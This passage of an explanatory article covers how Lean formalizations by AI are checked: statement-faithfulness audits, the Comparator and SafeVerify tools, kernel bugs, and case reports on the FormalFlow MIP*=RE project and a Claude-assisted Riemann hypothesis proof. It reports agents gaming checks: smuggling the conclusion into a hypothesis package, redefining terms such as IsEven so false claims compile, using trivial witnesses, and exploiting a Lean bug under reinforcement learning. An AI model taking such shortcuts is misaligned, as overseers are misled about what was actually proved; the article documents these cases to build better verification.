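Much of the audit relied on programs that look for risky patterns. For instance, when a statement subtracts one natural number from another, a program tries to prove from the hypotheses that the result can't be negative, and issues a warning if it fails. The auditors checked 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found 42 real faults and 13 false alarms. GPT-5.2 classified 45 of the 55 correctly but dismissed seven of the real faults.

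No such program can check whether a formal statement expresses the original problem. To test whether language models can, Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave them the English and Lean versions of 92 problems and asked about six kinds of error in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning, found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. GPT-5.2 found 91%, and 24% of the errors it reported were real. Both models were much better at finding missing conditions than mistranslations. Newer models may do better, but at these rates a person still has to check every reported error.

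*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean itself to gather evidence about a statement. A reviewer can remove a hypothesis to check whether it is needed. For example, the theorem that n − m + m = n for natural numbers assumes m ≤ n. Without that hypothesis, random testing finds the counterexample n = 0 and m = 1, because 0 − 1 + 1 is 1 in Lean. If the original proof still works after a hypothesis is removed, the hypothesis was superfluous, and the reviewer can ask why it is there. The tool can also replace the conclusion with "false". If the new statement can be proved, the hypotheses contradict each other.

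Counterexamples and contradictions are reliable evidence that a formal statement is unfaithful, but tests rarely find them. Che and colleagues ran the tests on 1,527 statements already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. They found counterexamples or contradictions for 47 statements. Of these, 45 were labelled unfaithful, which was only about 5% of all the unfaithful statements. Counting superfluous hypotheses as well raised the share to 8%. Most of the other unfaithful statements were true and had consistent premises, but were "about the wrong thing".

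A model judge, Qwen3.5-122B, found 87% of the unfaithful statements, far more than the tests in Lean did. It was much less reliable on graduate-level mathematics, where it flagged 78 of 143 statements and only 40 of those flags were correct.

A careful review can also go out of date. One change to Mathlib altered a definition used in the statements of 26 theorems without changing the text of those statements, so anyone who had already approved them had approved a different definition. A tool by Che and colleagues records every definition in the project that a statement depends on and flags the statement for a new review when one changes. They simulated 12,898 reviews across 229 pairs of consecutive Mathlib revisions. Only 118 needed repeating, but in 78 of those the theorem's text had not changed.

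### How faithfully models translate

In *autoformalization*, a model translates ordinary language into formal statements or proofs. Early results were poor. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites a finding from FormalMATH that 60.7% of the statements Lean accepted as well formed failed a check of their meaning.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether valid Lean translations were also faithful, using 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 198 of them (87.2%). Two model judges accepted 131 translations as faithful (57.7% of the 227 statements). Three people reviewed the other 67 valid translations, and the majority agreed that 54 were wrong.

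Feedback from Lean's compiler led to more faithful translations, but also to more unfaithful ones that compiled. With no other tools, it raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203, and the number the judges accepted as faithful from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but failed the judges' review rose from 9 to 76. A model can remove an error message by changing the claim, and the compiler cannot detect that the meaning has changed. In runs with feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of the translations that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24, though harder statements presumably also took longer.

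Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the same statements in one attempt each, without tools, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83.3% of each model's translations, compared with 20.7% of its own one-shot translations. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 rejected. They found only four real translation errors and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2. However, Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, and the same procedure had missed about one in six of the errors that people found in earlier translations. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training.

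A judge with fixed error rates becomes less useful as translators improve, because a larger share of its rejections are mistaken. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 270 of those and 70 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of those and 99 faithful ones, so 8% of its rejections are correct.

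*Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translated 20 research papers into Lean and proved all their results. Four experts in mathematical optimization judged 473 of the 494 statements faithful, or 95.7%. The system could change a statement while trying to prove it, and the reviewers counted any change that restricted the original claim as an error, even if it made the proof possible. The 21 unfaithful statements came from seven of the 20 papers, although Lean had accepted every proof.

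Experts can write formal statements themselves, but it takes a lot of time. For Jiang, He and colleagues' *FATE* (2025), an algebra benchmark, five Mathlib contributors formalized 200 problems in five workshops of more than five hours each. Two reviewers then spent over 20 hours each on corrections. Of the 100 hardest problems, 38 needed concepts that Mathlib didn't define, with an average of 2.4 new definitions each. For such problems, a reader must check the definitions as well as the line that states the theorem.

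### Comparator and SafeVerify

Once someone has written a reference statement, software can check that a submission proves exactly that statement. This check matters because reinforcement learning rewards a prover for anything the checker accepts. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that a bug in older versions of Lean let some failed proofs pass, and that at least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, but training can unintentionally reward a model for exploiting other faults.

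Comparator and SafeVerify guard against most such problems. Each tool compares the submission with a trusted reference file in which `sorry` stands in for the proof. Both tools have four main requirements, according to Lean's instructions for Comparator and the *SafeVerify* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index.

The submitted theorem must have the same statement as the reference, because a model under pressure to produce a proof may otherwise change it. Che and colleagues altered theorems, in some cases by removing a hypothesis, and asked a model to prove them. In one run, the model restored the missing hypothesis. Their software, which makes a similar comparison of statements, rejected the file.

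The definitions behind the statement must also be identical. Suppose the reference file contains this:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ m : Nat, n = 2 * m
theorem claim : IsEven 7 := by sorry
```

The claim is false, but a submission could redefine the word "even":

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := n = n
theorem claim : IsEven 7 := by simp [IsEven]
```

The text of the theorem statement is the same and the kernel accepts the file, but Comparator and SafeVerify would both reject it because the two definitions of `IsEven` differ.

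The proof may use only permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones, so it can't contain `sorry`. The tools also run the whole submission through the kernel again, because a malicious file could have tampered with the earlier compilation.

Comparator and SafeVerify differ mainly in how they handle compilation. A Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles, so Comparator compiles each submission in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can change. SafeVerify starts from files that are already compiled and leaves sandboxing to the user.

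Adamczewski compared SafeVerify and Comparator on Claude Opus 4.8's answers to the conjectures about integer sequences. SafeVerify had accepted 147 solutions. Comparator didn't confirm five of them, all for conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It did accept two that SafeVerify had rejected for lack of computing resources, which brought the score to 144.

Both tools can also let a submission fill in a missing definition, which makes cheating easier. For example, a reference file might leave a blank called "answer" and require a proof that a conjecture is true if and only if "answer" is. The blank is meant to be filled with "true" or "false", but a submission can fill it with the conjecture itself and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. Lean's instructions require a further check of any such submission, possibly by a person.

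### What remains trusted

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists what a user of Comparator still has to trust: Lean's logic, the kernel that implements it, Comparator itself, the sandbox, and the statement in the reference file.

How much someone must trust Lean's logic depends on the theorem. Suppose Lean proves that every number passes a test that a computer can carry out. If the theorem were false, some number would fail, and Lean could also prove that by running the test, so its logic would be inconsistent. As *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains, trusting such a theorem therefore requires assuming only that the logic is consistent. Other theorems generally require the stronger assumption that the logic proves only true statements.

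Lean's kernel has had bugs that could let it accept a proof of anything. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one in July 2026 with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it didn't affect Comparator. Six days after the fix for that bug, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for another, which could make Comparator accept an invalid proof too. A separate kernel, nanoda, didn't have the second bug but had a different one, and Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs.

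According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, Lean's developers pushed a fix for the second July bug within an hour of the report. They described the bug as a mistake in the program, not in Lean's logic. Adding independent kernels makes it harder for an invalid proof to pass all of them. The Lean Kernel Arena now tests more than a dozen kernels, written in languages such as C++, Rust and Haskell.

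Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't help when the reference statement is wrong. In Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, Boris Alexeev called mistranslation the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. Alexeev had used AI to formalize solutions to several Erdős problems.

Comparator and SafeVerify can't solve this problem because they compare one formal file with another, and neither file records what the user intended. If someone wrote the intended premises in a third file and compared the reference with that, the third file would need checking. At some point a person has to read a formal statement and decide whether it expresses the claim. Adamczewski and Bloom used software to translate 18 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, and Bloom read every translation.

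A user who asks a model for a conditional claim may have no expert to do this. If the model writes both the reference statement and the proof, Comparator adds little protection against a hidden premise. In the booklet example, the model could put its theorem about four times a number of sheets in both files. The statements would match, and Comparator would accept the proof.

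## Two case reports: a theorem behind MIP* = RE and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2026, language models wrote two Lean proofs that are too long for a person to read. One has 126,367 lines and proves a theorem about quantum computing that the result MIP* = RE depends on. The other proves the Riemann hypothesis and was about 17 million lines long when it first appeared. The first project published its development history, so we can see where its agents assumed things they were supposed to prove. The second published little of its history, but many people checked the finished proof within days.

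### A test for two provers

In MIP* = RE, a referee questions two provers who have unlimited computing power and want to convince the referee that the answer to some yes-or-no question is yes. The provers can't communicate during the questioning, so the referee can check their answers against each other. But they may share entangled quantum particles, which they can use to coordinate their answers in ways that no prior agreement would allow. MIP* is the class of questions for which a referee with modest computing power can reliably check a "yes" in this way. RE is the class of questions, such as whether a given program ever stops, for which a program can confirm a "yes" if it searches for long enough. The theorem states that the two classes are the same. It also refuted Connes' embedding conjecture, a problem in pure mathematics.

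The proof needs a way to check whether the provers are answering from one fixed polynomial or making up answers to suit each question. The *low individual-degree test* does this for polynomials in m variables, each with powers no higher than d, over a number system with q elements. In most rounds, the referee picks a random point, asks one prover for the polynomial's value there, and asks the other for the polynomial along a line through that point. For example, if the polynomial is x² + 3y, with arithmetic modulo 5, a prover who gets the line y = 2 should answer x² + 1, and a prover who gets the point (3, 2) should answer 0. These answers agree because 3² + 1 is 10, which is 0 modulo 5. In the remaining rounds, the referee gives both provers the same point and compares their values.

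The theorem, known as *quantum soundness*, is a conditional claim. If the provers pass the test with high probability, then each can choose a whole polynomial without knowing the question, and evaluating it nearly always gives the other prover's answer. The two polynomials also nearly always agree. The original proof of MIP* = RE relied on a similar test whose analysis had a gap. This weaker test replaced it, so MIP* = RE now depends on this theorem.

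*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 63-day formalization of the theorem using FormalFlow, a system that coordinates language-model agents. The agents wrote all the Lean code. Each worked on a small task in a shared repository, and other agents reviewed its changes. A blueprint linked the claims in the original paper to their Lean versions. People set the goals, resolved discrepancies between that paper and the code, and inspected the final theorem.

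### How missing steps became assumptions

At first, a task counted as finished when its theorem compiled. An agent that couldn't construct an object a lemma needed could therefore add a hypothesis that the object exists. Lean would correctly accept the lemma as a conditional claim, and the missing construction was left to whoever used the lemma next. An agent could do this without trying to cheat, because it saw only part of the code and that part compiled.

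On 12 April, an agent did this to the main theorem. The theorem took as input a structure named `MainFormalBridgePackage`, and one component of that structure was the theorem's own conclusion. Stripped of the quantum mechanics, it amounts to this:

```lean
structure BridgePackage (Q : Prop) : Prop where
  witness : Q

theorem main_theorem (Q : Prop) (bridge : BridgePackage Q) : Q :=
  bridge.witness
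```

`Q` stands for the conclusion. The proof opens the package and returns what was inside, so it proves only "if Q then Q".

Most of the usual checks don't catch this. The file contains no `sorry`, and the theorem depends on no custom axiom. The theorem isn't vacuous, because its premise holds whenever Q is true. Comparing the theorem with a trusted statement would reveal the extra input. Reading the theorem would also reveal it, but only to a reader who opened the definition of the package. Other readers would see only a technical-sounding name.

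Other shortcuts changed the conclusion or a definition. One lemma in the paper takes a measurement and produces *projectors*, a particularly simple kind of matrix, that are close to it. An early Lean version didn't require them to be close, and the agent satisfied it with the one-by-one matrix [1], which had nothing to do with the measurement, so the result couldn't be used in the next stage of the proof. Elsewhere the paper shows that a sum over the edges of a graph equals a certain matrix expression. An agent defined the sum to be that expression, so the equation was true by definition and Lean accepted a one-word proof.

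Lemmas that assume too much can't compromise a final theorem with the right statement, because Lean requires any proof that uses a lemma to supply its hypotheses. But they made the project seem further along than it was. Lemmas that looked finished didn't fit together, and someone had to find out why.

### One placeholder, 114 unfinished targets

Counting the remaining uses of `sorry` can understate how much of such a project is unfinished. On 29 April there was only one, in the main soundness theorem, but 114 of the blueprint's 283 target declarations were unfinished. Forty of these had a Lean statement but no completed proof. For the other 74, the statement or the results it depended on were still unsettled.

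The count stayed at one for 335 commits (saved changes to the code), through 8 May. Meanwhile, the agents kept finding necessary lemmas that nobody had listed, and by that date the blueprint had 672 targets, 292 of them unfinished.

The number of uses of `sorry` then rose to as many as ten during May, as agents went through the repository restoring the statements that the paper called for. Proofs that had relied on extra hypotheses no longer worked, and `sorry` marked the gaps. The count alone would have made these repairs look like a setback. The last `sorry` disappeared on 23 May.

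Stating an assumption as a hypothesis is good practice for a theorem that people will read, but it is much less useful for one of the thousands of intermediate lemmas in a library of 337 files. There, a `sorry` is easier to notice than an extra hypothesis, because software can search for it and it appears in axiom lists. Conditional lemmas are still useful while a proof is incomplete, so Lu and colleagues let agents keep them as helpers, with the missing step logged as a task. But any declaration representing a theorem from the paper had to have the paper's premises and conclusion, even if that brought back a `sorry`.

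### An assumption that was false

A missing step can be proved later if it is true, but one of the agents' assumptions was false. One stage of the proof requires finding the measurement that best matches the provers' answers. This optimization problem has a companion problem, called its *dual*, whose solution, a matrix Z, certifies that no better measurement exists. On 6 May, an agent added the hypothesis I ≤ Z, where I is the identity matrix, to show that the best measurement uses up all the available probability.

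A one-dimensional example shows that I ≤ Z can fail. In one dimension the matrices are ordinary numbers and I is 1. Suppose the only polynomials are the constants 0 and 1, and each matches a prover's answers half the time. The problem is to choose weights for the two constants, adding up to at most 1, that make the expected rate of matches as high as possible:

```
maximize    ½ t₀ + ½ t₁
subject to  t₀ ≥ 0,  t₁ ≥ 0,  t₀ + t₁ ≤ 1
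```

Any weights that add up to 1 achieve the best possible value, 1/2. The dual problem is to find the smallest number z that is at least as large as both matching rates, so z is also 1/2. The hypothesis I ≤ Z then becomes 1 ≤ 1/2.

The fact that the agent wanted is true in this example, since the best weights add up to 1. But the premise is false, so a lemma that requires it does not apply here. The usual test for vacuity would not have exposed the problem, because the premise can hold. If one of the constants matched the answers every time, z would be 1 and the premise would be true. The lemma therefore covered perfect provers but left out the imperfect ones that the theorem is meant for. On 19 May, agents proved the step without the assumption, and the last declarations that used it were removed from the library on 20 June.

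### Scanners and reviewers

As the same shortcuts recurred, Lu and colleagues added programs to look for them. One scanner checks declarations linked to the paper's results for names that agents tended to give to unproved assumptions. Another flags hypotheses that repeat a theorem's conclusion. The scanners at first only reported what they found, but later they blocked flagged changes from entering the library. When the researchers ran the final version of the name scanner on old copies of the code, it flagged 63 declarations in the copy from 6 May and none in copies from 11 May, the day the scanner came into use, or later.

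Assumptions could remain in the library even when the count was zero, and the declarations that assumed I ≤ Z were still there on 11 May. On the same day, the project dealt with another theorem that took three bounds as hypotheses although the paper proves them. Review agents had spotted the extra hypotheses by comparing the theorem with the paper. An agent saved the existing argument as a conditional helper, restored the original statement, and logged the missing step, which a later session proved.

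Agents could propose changes to the scanners and to the reviewers' instructions. Each review therefore used the instructions already in force, so an agent couldn't relax the rules in the same change that broke them. Lu and colleagues collected 21,651 review comments and reports, mostly about the mathematics and its agreement with the paper.

People didn't have to read most of the proof. The researchers put the main theorem and every definition it depends on into a single file that imports only Mathlib, and used Comparator to confirm that the library proves exactly that theorem. An expert who co-wrote the original paper compared the theorem and the project's corrections with the published version and, with the rest of the team, traced the definitions down to Lean's basic concepts. The finished theorem's substantive premises are that the provers' strategy passes the test with a given probability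 and that a number k satisfies two conditions. No premise is a package that contains the conclusion.

### Premises missing from the published theorem

Neither condition on k is quite the one in the original paper. In the proof, k controls how many random points the argument samples. The paper requires k to be at least md, the number of variables times the degree limit. Its bound on how far the chosen polynomials can disagree with the provers' answers is:

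```
100000 k² m⁴ × (ε^(1/40000) + (d/q)^(1/40000) + exp(−k / (2560000 m²)))
```

ε is the probability of failing the test. If d is 0, then md is 0, and the paper's condition allows k to be 0. The bound is then 0, so the theorem implies perfect agreement even for provers who sometimes fail the test.

A simple strategy shows that this promise is false. Suppose both provers answer 0 for every line and every point except one point, where they answer 1. They fail only when the referee picks that point in a line test, which is rare if there are many points. When d is 0, the only polynomials are constants, and no constant matches the answers at every point. The formal theorem therefore requires 0 < k.

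It also requires k to be at least 400md, because a probability estimate late in the proof needs that many samples. Lu and colleagues attribute the printed md to a typographical error. For this condition, their evidence shows only that the published argument needs the larger number, not that the theorem fails without it.

In Lean, `0 < k` and the package containing the conclusion are each an extra premise that makes an unprovable statement provable. Deciding that the first was a correction and the second a shortcut took mathematical judgment, and FormalFlow left that decision to people. When an agent suspected an error in the paper, it wrote a note giving the paper's claim, the obstacle and a proposed repair. A supervisor then decided whether to change the paper's statement or the Lean code. Agents wrote 25 such notes, several of them about mistakes in the paper's intermediate error bounds.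 None of these mistakes changed the final bound.

The agents had already included both conditions in an earlier version of the theorem, which covered only provers whose quantum systems have the same form. When they wrote a version for arbitrary pairs of systems, they went back to the paper's condition, which was wrong. The two conditions were restored on 23 May, the day the last `sorry` was removed.

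Lu and colleagues report that Thomas Vidick has since built on the library to complete a formal proof of MIP* = RE itself. In later work with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, they formalized a second component of that proof in 298.5 hours and improved the exponent in the bound from 1/40000 to 1/8192.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a Lean statement

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to the other complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If true, it would limit how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a smooth estimate.

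Levent Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November with a four-page note and a Lean archive of 175,187 files, but no paper for specialists to read. In the note, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that he and Claude had "formalized the arguments without assumptions" and that Claude had done much of the late work. According to Mint (2026), Alpöge also admitted to presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it, so confidence in the proof couldn't rest on his understanding of every step.

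In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published on 12 November, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions for interpreting a claim that Lean has checked a theorem: whether the formal statement is the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement, and whether the proof exploits a fault in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on 21 November, followed this list, answered all four questions favourably and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

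The statement was unusually easy to check because it was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the project that put it there, well before the proof existed. The statement is a conditional claim about a complex number s, with three premises: the zeta function is zero at s, s is not a negative even integer, and s is not 1. The conclusion is that the real part of s is 1/2. The last premise is there because the zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean assigns it a value there.

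A reader still has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which experts in Lean and number theory have examined. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the copy of Mathlib behind the proof matched the official one byte for byte. This rules out an altered copy that defines a different zeta function under the same name. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also tested whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a further check on the definition, because a badly wrong one would be unlikely to imply the right equivalents.

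To connect the statement with the proof, volunteers wrote a file that imports only Mathlib and states the Riemann hypothesis. Comparator and a second tool, con-leche, confirmed that the archive proves that statement. Sutherland's con-leche run covered five theorems, including the corresponding hypothesis for *Dirichlet L-functions*, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

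Sutherland then listed the axioms behind the five theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones, so nothing the theorems depend on contains a `sorry` or uses a custom axiom that asserts the hypothesis. This check wouldn't rule out a theorem like FormalFlow's early one, since "if Q then Q" needs no custom axioms, but the comparison of statements does. Alpöge's theorem is declared as `riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis`, with no hypotheses before the colon.

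### Checking the derivation

Several programs then checked the steps. Some went through the compiled files one at a time. Others read an *export*, a single 62-gigabyte list of every definition and proof that the theorems use. An export can't run code, so it gives a malicious file no chance to interfere with the checker. These were the results in Sutherland's record late on 20 November:

| Checker | Input | Result |
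|---|---|---|
| leanchecker, which uses Lean's own kernel | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 |
| lean4lean | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only after Sutherland raised a step limit |
| nanoda, written in Rust | Full export | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Full export | Accepted after 3 minutes on 64 threads |

Lean's kernel had therefore accepted every file, but it was still checking the export, which it reads on a single thread. The joint statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's own run of that check was unfinished on 22 November. The communities may have relied on somebody else's run, though this check mattered little given the other results.

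The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest Lean release declined to check the export because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. They didn't reject any step of the proof, and a newer con-leche handled the definition. These two checkers are worth running because each comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. The communities cite this as an answer to the worry that the proof exploits a flaw in Lean's logic itself.

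Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks from Alpöge's archive. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the files compiled, that the axioms were the three standard ones, and that both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the proof. He and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof, but no one has to take Claude's word for the outcome. Sutherland published the exported files, their digital fingerprints and the commands for checking them, and dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export.

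Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that the proof could now be wrong only if all these checkers shared an unnoticed bug. Xataka reports that Sutherland told *Scientific American* the chance that something was wrong was about zero.

### Theorems that had assumed the hypothesis

Many older theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis. In 1976, for instance, Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, by less than (√x ln x)/(8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that there are 78,498 primes below a million and that the estimate is about 78,627. The difference is about 129, within Schoenfeld's limit of about 550. Anyone could check a particular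 x by counting primes, but the claim about every x depended on the hypothesis.

If someone writes Schoenfeld's theorem in Lean, removing the assumption takes one line. In this outline, `PrimeBound` stands for the inequality and the dots stand for its conditional proof:

```lean
theorem bound_of_RH (h : RiemannHypothesis) : PrimeBound := ...

theorem prime_bound : PrimeBound :=
  bound_of_RH riemannHypothesis
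```

The second theorem supplies the proof that the first one requires, so nobody has to revisit Schoenfeld's argument. The same step works for theorems that have only a prose proof, though the result is only as reliable as that proof.

Alpöge's proof removes the condition from a theorem only if it covers the statement that the theorem assumes. Many papers assume the "generalized Riemann hypothesis", but they don't all mean the same statement. Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is fast and always correct if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, which Alpöge proved, so the test no longer needs that assumption. Christopher Hooley's 1967 proof of a conjecture of Emil Artin needs the hypothesis for the zeta functions of certain number fields, which the five theorems don't cover. Hooley's theorem therefore remains conditional for now, though Alpöge expects to extend the method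 further.

The same move occurs inside the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument and identifies one hard estimate, an upper bound on certain sums over primes that must hold throughout long stretches of numbers. The step from this estimate to the Riemann hypothesis was isolated, stated in Lean with the estimate as an explicit premise, and checked by two kernels. The complete proof supplies the estimate. FormalFlow's bridge package also put the hard part into a premise, but that premise was the conclusion itself, so everything remained to be proved.

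For now, mathematicians who want to understand the proof must rely on more conditional claims. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 22 November version derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which the guide proves outright. A person can follow that derivation but has to consult the Lean code for the rest. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes a post in which Alpöge wrote, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." Much of the code did turn out to be unnecessary. Datta reports that one team compressed the 17 million lines to about 76,000, fewer than in FormalFlow's library.

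### What the two successes leave open

Neither case gives a success rate. We hear about these projects because they worked, and nobody has counted the similar attempts that stalled. FormalFlow's history shows that capable agents repeatedly moved missing steps into hypotheses, but it covers only one project, which mostly used models from spring 2026 and changed its checks during the work. The Riemann hypothesis case provides less evidence, because a kernel's check of the finished proof doesn't show how many times Claude had earlier assumed something it should have proved.

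In both projects, people also knew in advance which theorem they wanted. FormalFlow had a published paper and the help of one of its authors. Alpöge had a short definition that other people had written and examined. Many of the results that AI companies release lack these advantages. Buzzard counted 290 recent OpenAI results that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had checked the code could easily have assumed that the main theorem was included.

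A harder case is the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, for which the company Axiom announced a formal proof. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the library's definitions of the *sporadic groups*, the exceptional entries in the catalogue. He thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and blocked the proof. But the theorem whose conclusion was in the package also had a proof, so a proof is persuasive evidence that a statement is right only once someone has ruled out the easy ways to get one.

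## Experiments on whether models keep to stated premises

When FormalFlow's agents needed a fact they couldn't prove, Lean required them to state it as a hypothesis. Prose has no such check, so a model can use an unstated fact or ignore a stated one and still write a plausible argument. Researchers test for this by changing a premise, leaving the rest of the problem alone, and seeing whether the answer changes as it should. If the answer is wrong, the model may be unable to work out what follows from the new premise, or it may have reasoned correctly from its prior assumptions instead. Good experiments include a control that helps distinguish these causes.

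### Premises that contradict common knowledge

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, generated 1,800 arguments from nine logical patterns. Half of the arguments are valid, and half have conclusions that are true in the real world. A valid argument can have a false conclusion. For example, the premises "all Siamese are cats" and "either some Siamese are not cats, or all cats are Siamese" imply that all cats are Siamese, which is false in the real world.

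They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on these arguments and five other datasets, and told the models to reason only from the premises. On average, the models got about 72% of problems right when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it conflicted. Adding steps to an argument didn't widen this gap, so the models weren't just losing track of long deductions. The gap depended more on the logical pattern. It was small for "if A then B; A; therefore B" but over 30 percentage points for the "either … or" pattern above, which involves a negation.

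The 72% isn't a clean measure of logical ability, because a model could ignore the premises, judge only the conclusion, and still do well on valid arguments with true conclusions. With invented subject matter, a model can't judge the conclusion from what it already knows. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs factual documents with fictitious versions made from the same templates, which keeps the structure and the logic of the questions the same. It reports lower performance on the fictitious versions.

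Some models released in 2025 had almost no gap. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". The table gives the percentage correct for five of the models.

| Model | Logic agrees with intuition | Logic conflicts with intuition |
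|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 98.4 |

Neither size nor training in step-by-step reasoning guarantees a small gap. GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, and the Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

A 2026 competition made the gap part of the score. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the organizers used 960 syllogisms, balanced by validity and believability. Another entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), gives the formula:

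score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The content effect averages two differences in accuracy, one between valid and invalid arguments and one between plausible and implausible ones. If accuracy and the content effect are both measured in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy and a content effect of 5 scores only 34.

### Suppositions that need other facts

"If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" A model has to set aside one fact, that Paris is in France, and keep another, that the tower is in Paris. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested this combination with yes-or-no questions about causes, for which guessing gives 50%. They compared four kinds of added premise:

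- A premise that repeats common knowledge, such as that heavy rain causes flooding. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored at least 90%.
- A new fact, such as that heavy rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Asked whether heavy rain improves Timmy's health, the models scored between 60% and 75%.
- A premise that contradicts common knowledge, such as that heavy rain makes deserts expand. Asked whether heavy rain promotes cactus growth, the models scored close to 50%.
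- An irrelevant premise. The models did well, and GPT-5 was nearly perfect.

GPT-5's poor results and the near-perfect scores on syllogisms come from different kinds of task. A syllogism's conclusion follows from its premises alone, whereas the cactus question also needs the unstated premise that cacti spread when deserts do. Answering it also requires deciding whether to keep assuming that too much rain is bad for a cactus. Someone who keeps that assumption could reasonably answer "no". A low score here may therefore reflect disagreement about which facts still hold under the supposition, as well as failure to accept the supposition.

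Longer answers are even harder to score. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) points out that an answer can sound plausible while drifting from its initial supposition.

### Helping models set knowledge aside

Joishy and colleagues first asked the model whether a premise or conclusion was true in the real world, then asked whether the conclusion followed. This cut the gap from 14 points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. The benefit disappeared when they put both requests in a single prompt. They think answering the factual question separately helps a model keep its beliefs apart from the rules of the exercise.

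Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, gave mixed results. Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 worked examples. Its accuracy rose to about 90% with new facts but barely improved with contradictory premises, possibly because OpenAI had already trained the model to stick to the truth. To avoid that complication, the researchers also trained small models from scratch on an invented set of facts. Fine-tuning these models on suppositions often damaged their knowledge of those facts.

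A third approach changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes small networks that take the activations for a sentence such as "All flowers need water" and predict those for "All X need Y". Mixing the predicted activations into the model's own is meant to weaken the influence of "flowers" and "water" while keeping the logical form. Replacing the words themselves can have a similar effect.

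### Arithmetic with its names disguised

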